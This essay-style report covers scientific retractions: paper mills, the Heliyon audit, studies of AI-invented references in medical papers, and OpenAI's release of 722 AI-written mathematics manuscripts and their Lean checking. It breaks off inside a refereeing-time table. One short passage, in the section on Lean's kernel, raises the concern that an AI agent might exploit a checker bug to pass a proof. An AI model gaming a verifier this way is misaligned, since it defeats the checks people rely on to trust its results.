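*2^(t/1.5 − t/3.3)*

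It doubles when the exponent equals 1, which gives

*t = 1 ÷ (1/1.5 − 1/3.3) = 2.75 years*

If both trends continued for a decade, there would be about 12 times as many suspect articles for each retracted one.

Richardson and colleagues matched 29,956 suspect articles to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found that journals had retracted 8,589 of them, or 28.7%. Extrapolating from the trends, they estimated that journals will only ever retract around 25% of suspect articles. Someone had already noticed every article on the lists they used, so the 28.7% is closer to an action probability (the chance that a journal retracts an article once someone has noticed it) than to coverage (the share of all mill articles that journals retract). Even if the lists contained half of all mill articles, coverage would be only about 14%, and Richardson and colleagues report a consensus among experts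 that the vast majority remain undetected.

Strong evidence doesn't guarantee a retraction either. The same study found 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images, which imply that the experiments did not take place as described. Journals had retracted 34.1% of these articles.

The researchers also found that a few editors had handled many of the problem articles. At PLOS ONE, they flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had accepted unusually many articles that later drew retractions or critical comments, or whose own submissions repeatedly went to such editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. An integrity team with limited time could therefore find a large share of the bad papers by starting with a small number of editors.

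Another comparison suggests that paper mills target particular fields. In several closely related areas of RNA biology, journals corrected a steady 1.5% to 2.5% of articles, so readers seem to check each area about equally. Retraction rates varied much more, from about 0.1% for studies of the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of around 4% for studies of microRNAs and cancer. Richardson and colleagues think good-faith mistakes are unlikely to explain rates that high.

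The growth figures are less certain than the evidence of coordination. The lists contain suspected fraud that someone has reported, and more people are now looking for it. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic fraud may always have been common and only recently come to light. A doubling time of 1.5 years also can't last indefinitely, since suspect articles would eventually outnumber all articles. The 25% forecast assumes that publishers will keep acting much as they have, but an audit of a large journal can change their behavior.

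### Annual totals

The Hindawi retractions make the yearly figures hard to interpret. Journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, according to a Nature analysis summarised by Medical Brief, and over 8,000 of those were Hindawi's. That leaves about 2,000 from other publishers, although the 10,000 and 8,000 are both minimums from before the end of the year.

The growth of the Retraction Watch Database gives a rough indication of the pace of retractions since then. Richardson and colleagues downloaded 47,387 records in March 2024. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the total had passed 63,000 by January 3, 2026, and its mid-November count was above 68,000. The database grew by about 16,000 records in the first 22 months and by another 5,000 or so in the next ten. These increases aren't annual totals of retractions, because they include older ones that staff added late. Still, the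 pace seems to have stayed well above 2,000 a year after the main Hindawi clean-up.

In *Rising Retraction Rates*, Bradford attributes about a fifth of the health and basic life science articles retracted between 2016 and 2025 to paper mills. This is much lower than MDPI's 43%, partly because MDPI's category also includes articles whose peer review was compromised without a mill's involvement. All retractions together still amount to less than 1% of the biomedical articles published in the same year.

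### The Heliyon audit

Heliyon, an Elsevier journal that accepts papers from across the sciences, published more than 17,000 articles in 2024. That September, Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science index, stopped indexing Heliyon's new articles because of concerns about quality. Many universities count only publications in indexed journals, so authors had good reason to submit elsewhere. According to Retraction Watch's *Mega-journal Heliyon retracts hundreds of papers after internal audit* (2026), Elsevier found manipulated citations, compromised peer review and irregular authorship, and decided to investigate every article since the journal's launch.

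The investigation covered over 40,000 articles and took 18 months, which was longer than expected according to Elsevier's own account, *Lessons from a large-scale audit* (Clear, 2026). Elsevier had to correspond with authors, deal with legal questions and build a system to track the decision on each article. Staff used software to find duplicated images and other warning signs, but people made the final decisions.

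Heliyon's internal audit led to 1,197 notices, including 687 retractions, 317 corrections of authors' errors, 108 editor's notes and 80 expressions of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026). The notices affected about 3% of everything the journal had published in 12 years. Clarivate lifted its hold on the journal in May 2026.

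The retractions alone come to about 1.7% of the articles. Retraction Watch reports that Heliyon retracted only around two dozen articles a year in 2023 and 2024, before the audit had much effect. As at CNET, a systematic review found far more problems than ordinary complaints had. The audit covered roughly 2,200 articles a month, faster than Heliyon published them in its busiest year, when it averaged about 1,400 a month.

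Elsevier had an unusually strong reason to pay for the audit, because Heliyon's output fell to about 3,000 articles in 2025 while the hold was in place. Elsevier says the audit confirmed the integrity of the vast majority of articles, but, like CNET, it was checking its own work, and it wanted the journal back in the index.

### Differences between publishers

Oppenlaender compared 46,087 retractions by ten publishers, using entries from 1997 to early 2026.

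| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 articles | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 320.02 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 283.77 | 651 |
| PLOS | 26.82 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 17.70 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 9.06 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 6.50 | 758 |
| Wiley | 6.21 | 940 |
| ACM | 5.65 | 189 |
| SAGE | 5.46 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 3.97 | 558 |

Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, but much of that gap probably reflects how thoroughly each publisher has searched. The Heliyon audit led to roughly 170 retractions per 10,000 articles, more than 40 times the rate for Elsevier as a whole. Heliyon was already under suspicion, so audits of other Elsevier journals might not find as many. Still, Elsevier's low overall rate is weak evidence that its other journals are free of paper-mill articles.

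A publisher's retraction record can depend heavily on one discovery. Nearly all of the computing society ACM's 354 retractions come from two sets of conference papers retracted in 2021, and none are for plagiarism or misconduct. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". It keeps fully removed articles in an archive closed to the public, so outsiders can't check what it took down.

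Fast retractions can come with little explanation. The engineering society IEEE has by far the shortest lag, but the database marks 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions as having limited or no information in the notice. PLOS takes more than four years on average and gives a much wider range of reasons. Its journals also more often use corrections and expressions of concern, which can warn readers during a longer inquiry.

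Mill fraud involves many more people than older scandals did. Joachim Boldt, the most-retracted individual in Oppenlaender's data, has 129 retractions. Hindawi's retractions involve 37,781 authors, only 7.2% of whom had two or more Hindawi retractions. A sleuth who finds one fraudulent article by a serial offender can check that person's other work, but this turns up much less when most authors appear only once.

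### Fraud before and after generative AI

Most of the fraud behind these figures was possible without a chatbot. Publishers have known since at least 2010 about firms that sell papers or evade peer review, and Hindawi suspended its special issues six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The growth rates in the PNAS study are also based largely on older articles, since its projections start in 2020. Earlier mills did use software to disguise copied text. The software often replaced standard scientific terms with strange synonyms, known as "tortured phrases", which sleuths could easily search for to find suspect papers.

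Generative AI makes the manuscript itself much cheaper to produce. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025), a letter responding to the PNAS study, argues that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. A chatbot can also write fluent text without the odd synonyms. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that pressure to publish was the kindling, mills were the gasoline, and AI is an accelerant.

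The mill still has to get the article accepted, which may leave traces that AI can't easily hide. UKSG's *Correcting the record* argues for examining citation networks instead of the text, because articles from unidentified mills often cite retracted ones. It promotes Signals, a detection tool that works this way, so its optimism about the method deserves some caution. But Richardson and colleagues' results on editors support the general idea of looking at the relationships around an article.

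Recent retractions do not yet show how much AI has added to the paper-mill problem. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* reports that one Elsevier journal had retracted 120 papers since June 2026, nearly all of them published in 2024 and 2025. Elsevier mentioned manipulated peer review, plagiarism, duplicated images and authorship problems, all of which were familiar before ChatGPT. MDPI found that some of the articles retracted in 2025 cite papers that don't exist, a possible sign of AI writing, but did not say how many of the articles AI had written.

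Retraction data are also incomplete because journals take a long time to retract articles. At most of the large publishers that Oppenlaender studied, the median delay is between one and a half and two and a half years. Many of the articles that mills produced with 2025 and 2026 models will therefore not appear in the data until 2027 or later, if journals retract them at all.

### After the notice

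Retracted articles often continue to influence other work. Oppenlaender cites research that found them in later scientific papers and in public policy documents. Retraction Watch reported in August 2026 that just over 400 US patents cite retracted papers, though some of those patents may have cited the work before its retraction.

Mills also sell citations, so a retracted article's citation count can exaggerate its influence on real research. The harm to honest scientists is easier to see in the laboratory. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney and a co-author of the PNAS study, told Bradford that groups waste time and money trying to repeat experiments that never took place.

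Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who studies scientific publishing, doubts that retractions accomplish much. He told Bradford that a prominent editorial note would be enough to expose fraud and that scientists move on from bad studies. This may be true of specialists, but newcomers, patent lawyers and policy staff are less likely to hear informally that a paper is worthless.

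Flintoft and colleagues recommend that publishers add each retraction to the article's metadata, the machine-readable record that search tools and reference software use. Crossref, an organisation that maintains such records for publishers, acquired the Retraction Watch Database in 2023 and made it openly available. A journal could use the database to check automatically whether a new manuscript cites retracted articles.

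AI models could also use the retraction database. Richardson and colleagues warn that large language models cannot yet distinguish sound research from fraudulent work. A model trained on an article before its retraction will lack the later notice unless it looks the article up when answering. Even a system that checked every source against the database would miss the 71% of suspected mill articles that journals have not retracted.

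## Invented references in medical papers

Language models sometimes cite articles that do not exist. These references are hard to spot by eye because they usually suit the topic, name real researchers and follow the journal's format. They are easy to check, though, because nobody has to repeat an experiment to find out whether an article exists.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, almost published an invented reference. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing the risk, checked the references himself, but a journal editor questioned one and it turned out to be invented. He told Lin (2026), in *Is AI Creating a Crisis in Biomedical Research?*, that this made him want to know how many such references get through peer review. In May 2026 he and four colleagues published an audit as a letter in The Lancet.

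### How the audit worked

The team used the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) puts the sample at 2,471,758 papers from January 1, 2023, to February 18, 2026, with 125.6 million references. The researchers kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each article in its index. That left 97.1 million references and excluded 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

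For each reference, the software looked up the identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the article it found with the one the paper claimed to cite. A series of filters, including a language model, then removed mismatches caused by harmless differences, such as a shortened title. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains, a reference that appeared in none of the four counted as fabricated, even if its identifier belonged to a real article, while one that existed under a different identifier counted as a reference error.

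Independent reviewers checked 500 records by hand and put the system's precision, the share of its flags that were right, at 91%. They did not estimate recall, the share of all invented references that the system caught. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

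The audit probably missed invented references far more often than it wrongly flagged real ones. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference had picked up a real article's identifier. In a comment below Retraction Watch's report, one reader suggested that publishers' software often adds these identifiers while looking for the closest match. The same reader reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references with both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

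### What the audit found

The system identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. (Retraction Watch printed the first number as 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026.

News reports also give a rate of 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers for early 2026. The one in 277 figure is the share of papers with at least one invented reference, or about 36 per 10,000. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.6 invented references per affected paper, up from a little over one in 2023. The number of invented references has therefore grown faster than the number of papers containing them.

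Of the affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two invented references and 246 had three or more, according to CIDRAP. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. The team also found signs of paper mills, such as two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 invented references on unrelated subjects.

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These rates almost certainly count papers with invented references, although some reports describe them as counts of the references themselves. The whole sample had 16.4 invented references per 10,000 papers, so if the rates counted references, nearly every paper would have to be a review. The higher rate matters because guideline writers rely on reviews when advising on clinical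 care. Topaz told Lin that his team had not followed patients and could not say whether any had come to harm.

The audit can't establish how much of the increase is due to AI. The rise began in mid-2024. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so this is about when papers written with early chatbots would have come out. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills and changes in the archive's selection of journals as possible causes.

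### Two larger estimates

In April 2026 the journal Nature published a higher estimate in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software. Grounded AI took a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, divided equally among Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

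The company had previously used two AI models to write 20,000 papers and learned from them what kinds of reference errors AI tends to make. It used this to rank the publications by risk, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 had only genuine references, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

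Those 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample. If the same were true of the roughly 7 million scholarly works published in 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. For the five publishers sampled, this rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the calculation assumes that no publication outside the top 100 has an invalid reference, even though Grounded AI had flagged a few hundred more as carrying some risk. Whether the rate holds for thousands of other publishers is much less certain.

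Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a statistical approach in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They searched for each title in two large catalogues, used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match, for example because a catalogue didn't list the journal or the software had misread the title.

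The researchers measured the share of untraceable references before language models became common and counted only the increase above that level. By August 2025 the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated that the four archives had gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

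| | Lancet audit | Nature and Grounded AI | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2.47 million biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | About 4,000 publications of all kinds, 2025 | 2.5 million papers in four archives, 2020 to 2025 |
| What counts | References with a PubMed identifier whose titles are in none of four databases | Publications with a reference that reporters could not trace | Untraceable titles above the level before language models |
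| Result | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | 65 publications, or over 110,000 if scaled up | 146,932 references in 2025 |
| Identifies individual papers | Yes | Yes | No |

Estimates of invented references differ widely even within PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 there in August 2025, based on a 10% sample. The Lancet audit by Topaz's team implies roughly 340 a month, based on its rate for the last quarter of 2025. Much of this difference probably comes from references without a PubMed identifier, which the audit excluded. Invented articles are most likely to appear among those references.

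The statistical method could also overcount. If authors have cited more obscure sources since 2022 for some other reason, that increase would look like AI invention. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, and they found higher rates in fields where authors seem to use AI more for writing. I trust the upward trend, which all this evidence supports, more than any of the totals.

The smaller count is more useful for correcting the papers, because Topaz's team can tell a publisher which ones to check. A population estimate can't show whether a particular untraceable reference is invented or just obscure.

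### Why so few papers had corrections

When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, so they had acted on about 45. Coverage was at most 1.6%, close to the 1.9% Maier found for factual errors in newspapers.

Newspapers could say that nobody had told them about most of their errors, but software can easily find invented references. Topaz told ThePrint in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that the core of the method is a yes-or-no search for the cited work and that "the barrier is institutional, not technological". This could mean that publishers know about these papers and have decided to do nothing, though it does not prove it.

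The team recorded the February figure three months before publishing the audit. At that time, a publisher that had not run a similar check would usually not have known that a paper was affected, so the figure doesn't show that publishers failed to act on known problems. Until the audit came out, most of the failure was probably in detection, although the check was easy to run and publishers could have chosen to do it.

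Many of the papers were also new. If the archive grew at a steady pace, roughly three quarters of the affected papers came out in 2025 or early 2026. Retractions usually take so long that few of those papers would have had a notice by February, even if someone had complained promptly. But age can't fully explain why publishers acted on so few papers. By the same calculation, about 280 of the papers dated from 2023, and even if all 45 or so actions had concerned those, publishers would have dealt with only one in six.

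Cases that publishers did know about better show what happens at the decision stage. In January 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, reported on PubPeer that a paper in the International Dental Journal cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. The journal corrected the paper in March. A co-author said that ChatGPT had suggested the faulty reference and that it did not affect the paper's conclusions.

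A Springer Nature journal took much longer over a similar complaint. On November 13, 2025, DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published a paper criticising PubPeer that cited a nonexistent article attributed to Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch. The publisher had flagged the paper by November 24, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). Commenters on PubPeer reported that five of the paper's references did not appear to exist. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reported that the journal still had not updated the article nearly a year later. The paper's last author is the journal's editor-in-chief.

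Part of the delay comes after detection, when an editor has to ask the authors what they meant to cite, check the replacement and decide whether the paper's argument still holds. In March 2026 a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a paper on bowel surgery did not exist. According to *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026), the author blamed an oversight that a brain injury had contributed to, and sent Retraction Watch a new list that contained more nonexistent sources, then a final one with real references.

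Still, 2,810 papers is a manageable number for the whole industry, since Elsevier issued more than a thousand notices after auditing Heliyon alone. If publishers take no action on most of the Lancet papers now that the audit is public, lack of staff will be a weak excuse. The larger estimates would be harder to handle because 110,000 publications would be about ten times the number of articles retracted in 2023.

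### Correction or retraction

Editors also disagree about how journals should respond to an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract any paper that contains one. They reason that authors are responsible for the whole paper and would check their references more carefully if they risked a retraction.

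Topaz disagrees with such a strict rule. He told Retraction Watch that retraction makes sense when the invented references are central to a paper's conclusions, but that a correction may be more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are invented. He thinks many of those are honest mistakes by authors who didn't check an AI tool's output.

A middle position is that the seriousness of an invented reference depends on how the paper uses it. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) distinguish ordinary citations from those that serve as data, as they can in a review. An invented source in a review's evidence is much like an invented measurement in an experiment. In an introduction, it may only leave a background sentence unsupported.

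I find this more persuasive than automatic retraction, which would remove sound studies over a careless sentence. But an invented reference suggests that nobody read the source. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often reflect broader problems with a paper. An editor who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the manuscript before settling for a correction.

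The disagreement could explain why so few papers are retracted, but not why papers carry no notice at all. The 98.4% includes papers without even a correction. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, says a journal must publicly correct an invented reference even when it does not affect the findings.

Treating invented references as misconduct would slow corrections further. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that the author's institution, not the journal, has to judge it. A journal can correct a paper without such a finding, because the cited article doesn't exist, regardless of what the author intended.

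### Screening before publication

Publishers have responded mainly by checking new manuscripts. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was investing in software and specialist staff. It sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects those where the problem is extensive. PLOS said it was exploring options for screening references at all its journals. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not answer in the short time before the Lancet letter came out.

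Some publishers had already begun checking references. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns, and Frontiers has built its own, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. She does not let those authors resubmit the work.

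The Lancet journals also screen submissions for references that no database can verify. In *Ghost References: A Conversation with The Lancet's Deputy Editor* (Lin, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, their deputy editor and head of research integrity, said the journals will reject a paper with inappropriate invented references even after initially accepting it. She added that current tools can't reliably catch the most convincing ones, and called for publishers to agree on how to handle the invented references they find.

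More journals may soon get such checks without building anything. In September 2026, Grounded AI and the publishing technology company Silverchair announced that they would add Grounded AI's checker to ScholarOne, Silverchair's submission system (Hansen, 2026, *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*). Someone will still have to review the flagged references. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, and even the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 of 71 genuine references.

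It is not clear how many invented references journals were stopping before these changes. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Both could be right, because the study covered only papers that a journal eventually published, not manuscripts that editors rejected over their references. Journals may reject many such manuscripts but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

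New papers may also be improving for other reasons. The Lancet audit stops in February 2026 and the other two studies cover nothing after 2025, so they would miss any later improvement. Resnik and Hosseini cite industry reports that some AI tools now invent fewer references because they validate them first. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch suggested in the headline of its weekly round-up that invented references "may be a thing of the past". This is too little evidence to conclude that the rise has ended, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 trend continued.

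Publishers have said much less about papers already in print. All five publishers in the Nature analysis told Naddaf and Quill they would investigate the publications it had flagged, and Taylor & Francis said it was already looking into some of them. No publisher appears to have announced a similar review of the 2,810 papers from the Lancet audit. Individual complaints still bring some cases to light. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes one from September 2026, when Wiley was investigating a chapter in a 2024 book after an ecologist could not find a study it cited.

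Topaz told Lin that cleaning up published papers is the hardest of his team's recommendations to carry out, because it is expensive, no organisation wants responsibility for it, and researchers have little incentive to revisit old work. Waiting could make the cleanup harder. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work just because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Authors and reference-checking software that look up an invented article may now find a record of it.

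## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

An expert may need days to check a new mathematical proof, while a computer can look up a reference in seconds. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an AI model it had not released. They covered 372 families of results in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

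OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, instead of a preprint archive such as arXiv, which limits submissions. It published rules for revising and citing them and promised to keep every earlier version public. It also warned that the papers were at different stages of verification and that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". The warning appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release.

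### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7, less than 24 hours after posting them. In its change log, cited in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company attributed the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

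By October 9 OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified what some results assumed or depended on, and fixed an outdated citation. It attached an explanation of the flaw to each of the three withdrawn papers.

OpenAI had changed or withdrawn 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, within three days. The three withdrawals attracted most of the attention, but a proof that needed repair was also faulty when OpenAI released it. Some of the other revisions may only have clarified correct papers.

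The number of withdrawals does not seem to have grown quickly after that. It was still three on November 12, according to Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London.

### How one sign error undid three papers

Retraction Watch links to one of the withdrawn manuscripts, which is dated September 18 and concerns Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional geometric objects. Mathematicians study these classes as a difficult case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had the manuscript for 18 days before the release and did not notice what was wrong with it.

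The mathematics is highly technical, but a simpler example shows how much one sign can matter. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the equation *x² = c* has a solution among the ordinary (real) numbers as long as *c* is not negative. Paper A calculates that *c* is 4 and uses the theorem to obtain *x*. But the calculation dropped a minus sign, and *c* is actually −4, so the theorem doesn't apply and no such *x* exists. Papers B and C prove further things about that *x*, so even if every step they add is correct, their results describe a number that doesn't exist.

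An author can fix many sign errors without changing the result. OpenAI's policy is to withdraw only papers it cannot repair, so this error was presumably more serious.

The release contains many groups of related papers. It has an average of 1.9 manuscripts per family, and papers in a family may share a construction or rely on one another's results. If a result depends on *n* separate arguments, and each has an independent probability *p* of containing a fatal error, the chance that all of them are sound is

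*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 5%, a result that depends on one argument has a 95% chance of being sound, one that depends on three has an 86% chance, and one that depends on ten has a 60% chance. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest error rate in individual arguments can make results that combine them much less reliable.

Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but a theorem has usually been in use for years before much depends on it, and people who use it sometimes discover that it is wrong. OpenAI released the foundations and the papers built on them on the same day. Because one model wrote all the papers, it may also have made similar mistakes in unrelated ones, and tracing dependencies would not reveal those mistakes.

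An error could also spread beyond OpenAI's own papers. One family in the release concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain problems are for computers. Computer scientists have spent more than two decades proving results that depend on it. A correct proof would settle many of those results at once, so an undetected mistake in a claimed proof would mislead everyone who relied on it.

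Well-recorded dependencies do make errors easier to correct. OpenAI could withdraw all three papers together because it knew which ones used the faulty construction.

### What Lean checks

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Mathematicians use it with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

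A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for an expert reader to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. If a proof in Lean uses a theorem that applies only to non-negative numbers, it must also prove that the number in question is not negative. Lean would therefore reject the proof in paper A. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code.

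Lean itself can contain errors. Its kernel, a small core program, must approve every proof, and in 2026 people using AI found several bugs in the kernel and in similar checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A public collection now contains 36 checkers. Breitner also built a checker that has been formally proved correct, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

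Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. With several checkers in use, an invalid proof getting past Lean seems a smaller risk than a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but it cannot check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

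Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and *0³ + 0³ = 0³*. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but would reject any attempted proof of it.

That mistake is relatively safe because it makes the statement false. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A reader who saw only that the code had passed would think someone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

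The most obvious mismatches in OpenAI's release were incomplete formalizations. Xena reports that 290 theorems came with Lean code and that for around 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did so. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive result in its own right. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem, though that paper may already be among the 38.

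For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the code with the paper. As of mid-November nobody had done this systematically, though Xena saw no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Comparing the two can be quick for a mathematician who knows Lean, unless Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of that theorem, but Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it too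 easy to prove.

Google DeepMind takes a similar view of *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalized papers. A notice on the collection's website says that Lean has checked the proofs, but that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the original papers.

Even running the code can be difficult. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which few referees have.

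Papers with Lean code therefore need a different kind of referee. The referee can skip the argument, which a specialist reviewing an ordinary proof has to follow, but has to know both the subject and Lean well enough to spot a misplaced condition in a definition.

### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, a correction rate of 0.4%. An error rate that low would be excellent for unrefereed mathematics, but the correction rate also depends on how many manuscripts anyone had read closely in the first day.

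The denominator of 722 is too large because Lean had already ruled out mistakes of this kind in the theorems it checked. That leaves about 400 manuscripts without Lean code. The three withdrawals all came from one original error. The table shows what that one error would imply if people had closely checked different numbers of the 400 manuscripts. It assumes that the manuscripts they checked were typical and that they caught every fatal error.

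| Manuscripts checked | Share with a fatal error of their own | Expected number among 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 4 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 1 |

Nobody has published how many manuscripts experts checked on October 7, but it is hard to imagine that they read all 400 closely in a day. The manuscripts they chose were probably not typical, because mathematicians tend to start with the most famous problems or those closest to their own work. Papers on those problems could be better or worse than the rest.

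Xena still counted only three retractions five weeks later, which is mildly encouraging because readers had had much more time to find errors. The count would be stronger evidence if anyone had recorded which papers they had read in full and found correct. Mathematicians have a reason to report an error, but often say nothing when they don't find one.

A random audit would give a much better estimate of the error rate than the number of withdrawals does. Suppose specialists checked 50 of the 400 manuscripts, chosen at random, and found fatal errors in five. The share of the 400 with fatal errors would then probably be between about 3% and 22%, which is still a wide range.

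### How long a full check would take

The time needed to referee the papers that have no Lean code depends mainly on how thorough the referees are. The estimates below assume 400 manuscripts and a working year of 1,800 hours. The hours per paper are rough assumptions, since mathematics papers vary widely in length and difficulty.

| | Quick check | Full check | Two full checks of harder papers |
|---|---|---|---|
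| Referees per paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours per referee | 10 | 40 | 100 |
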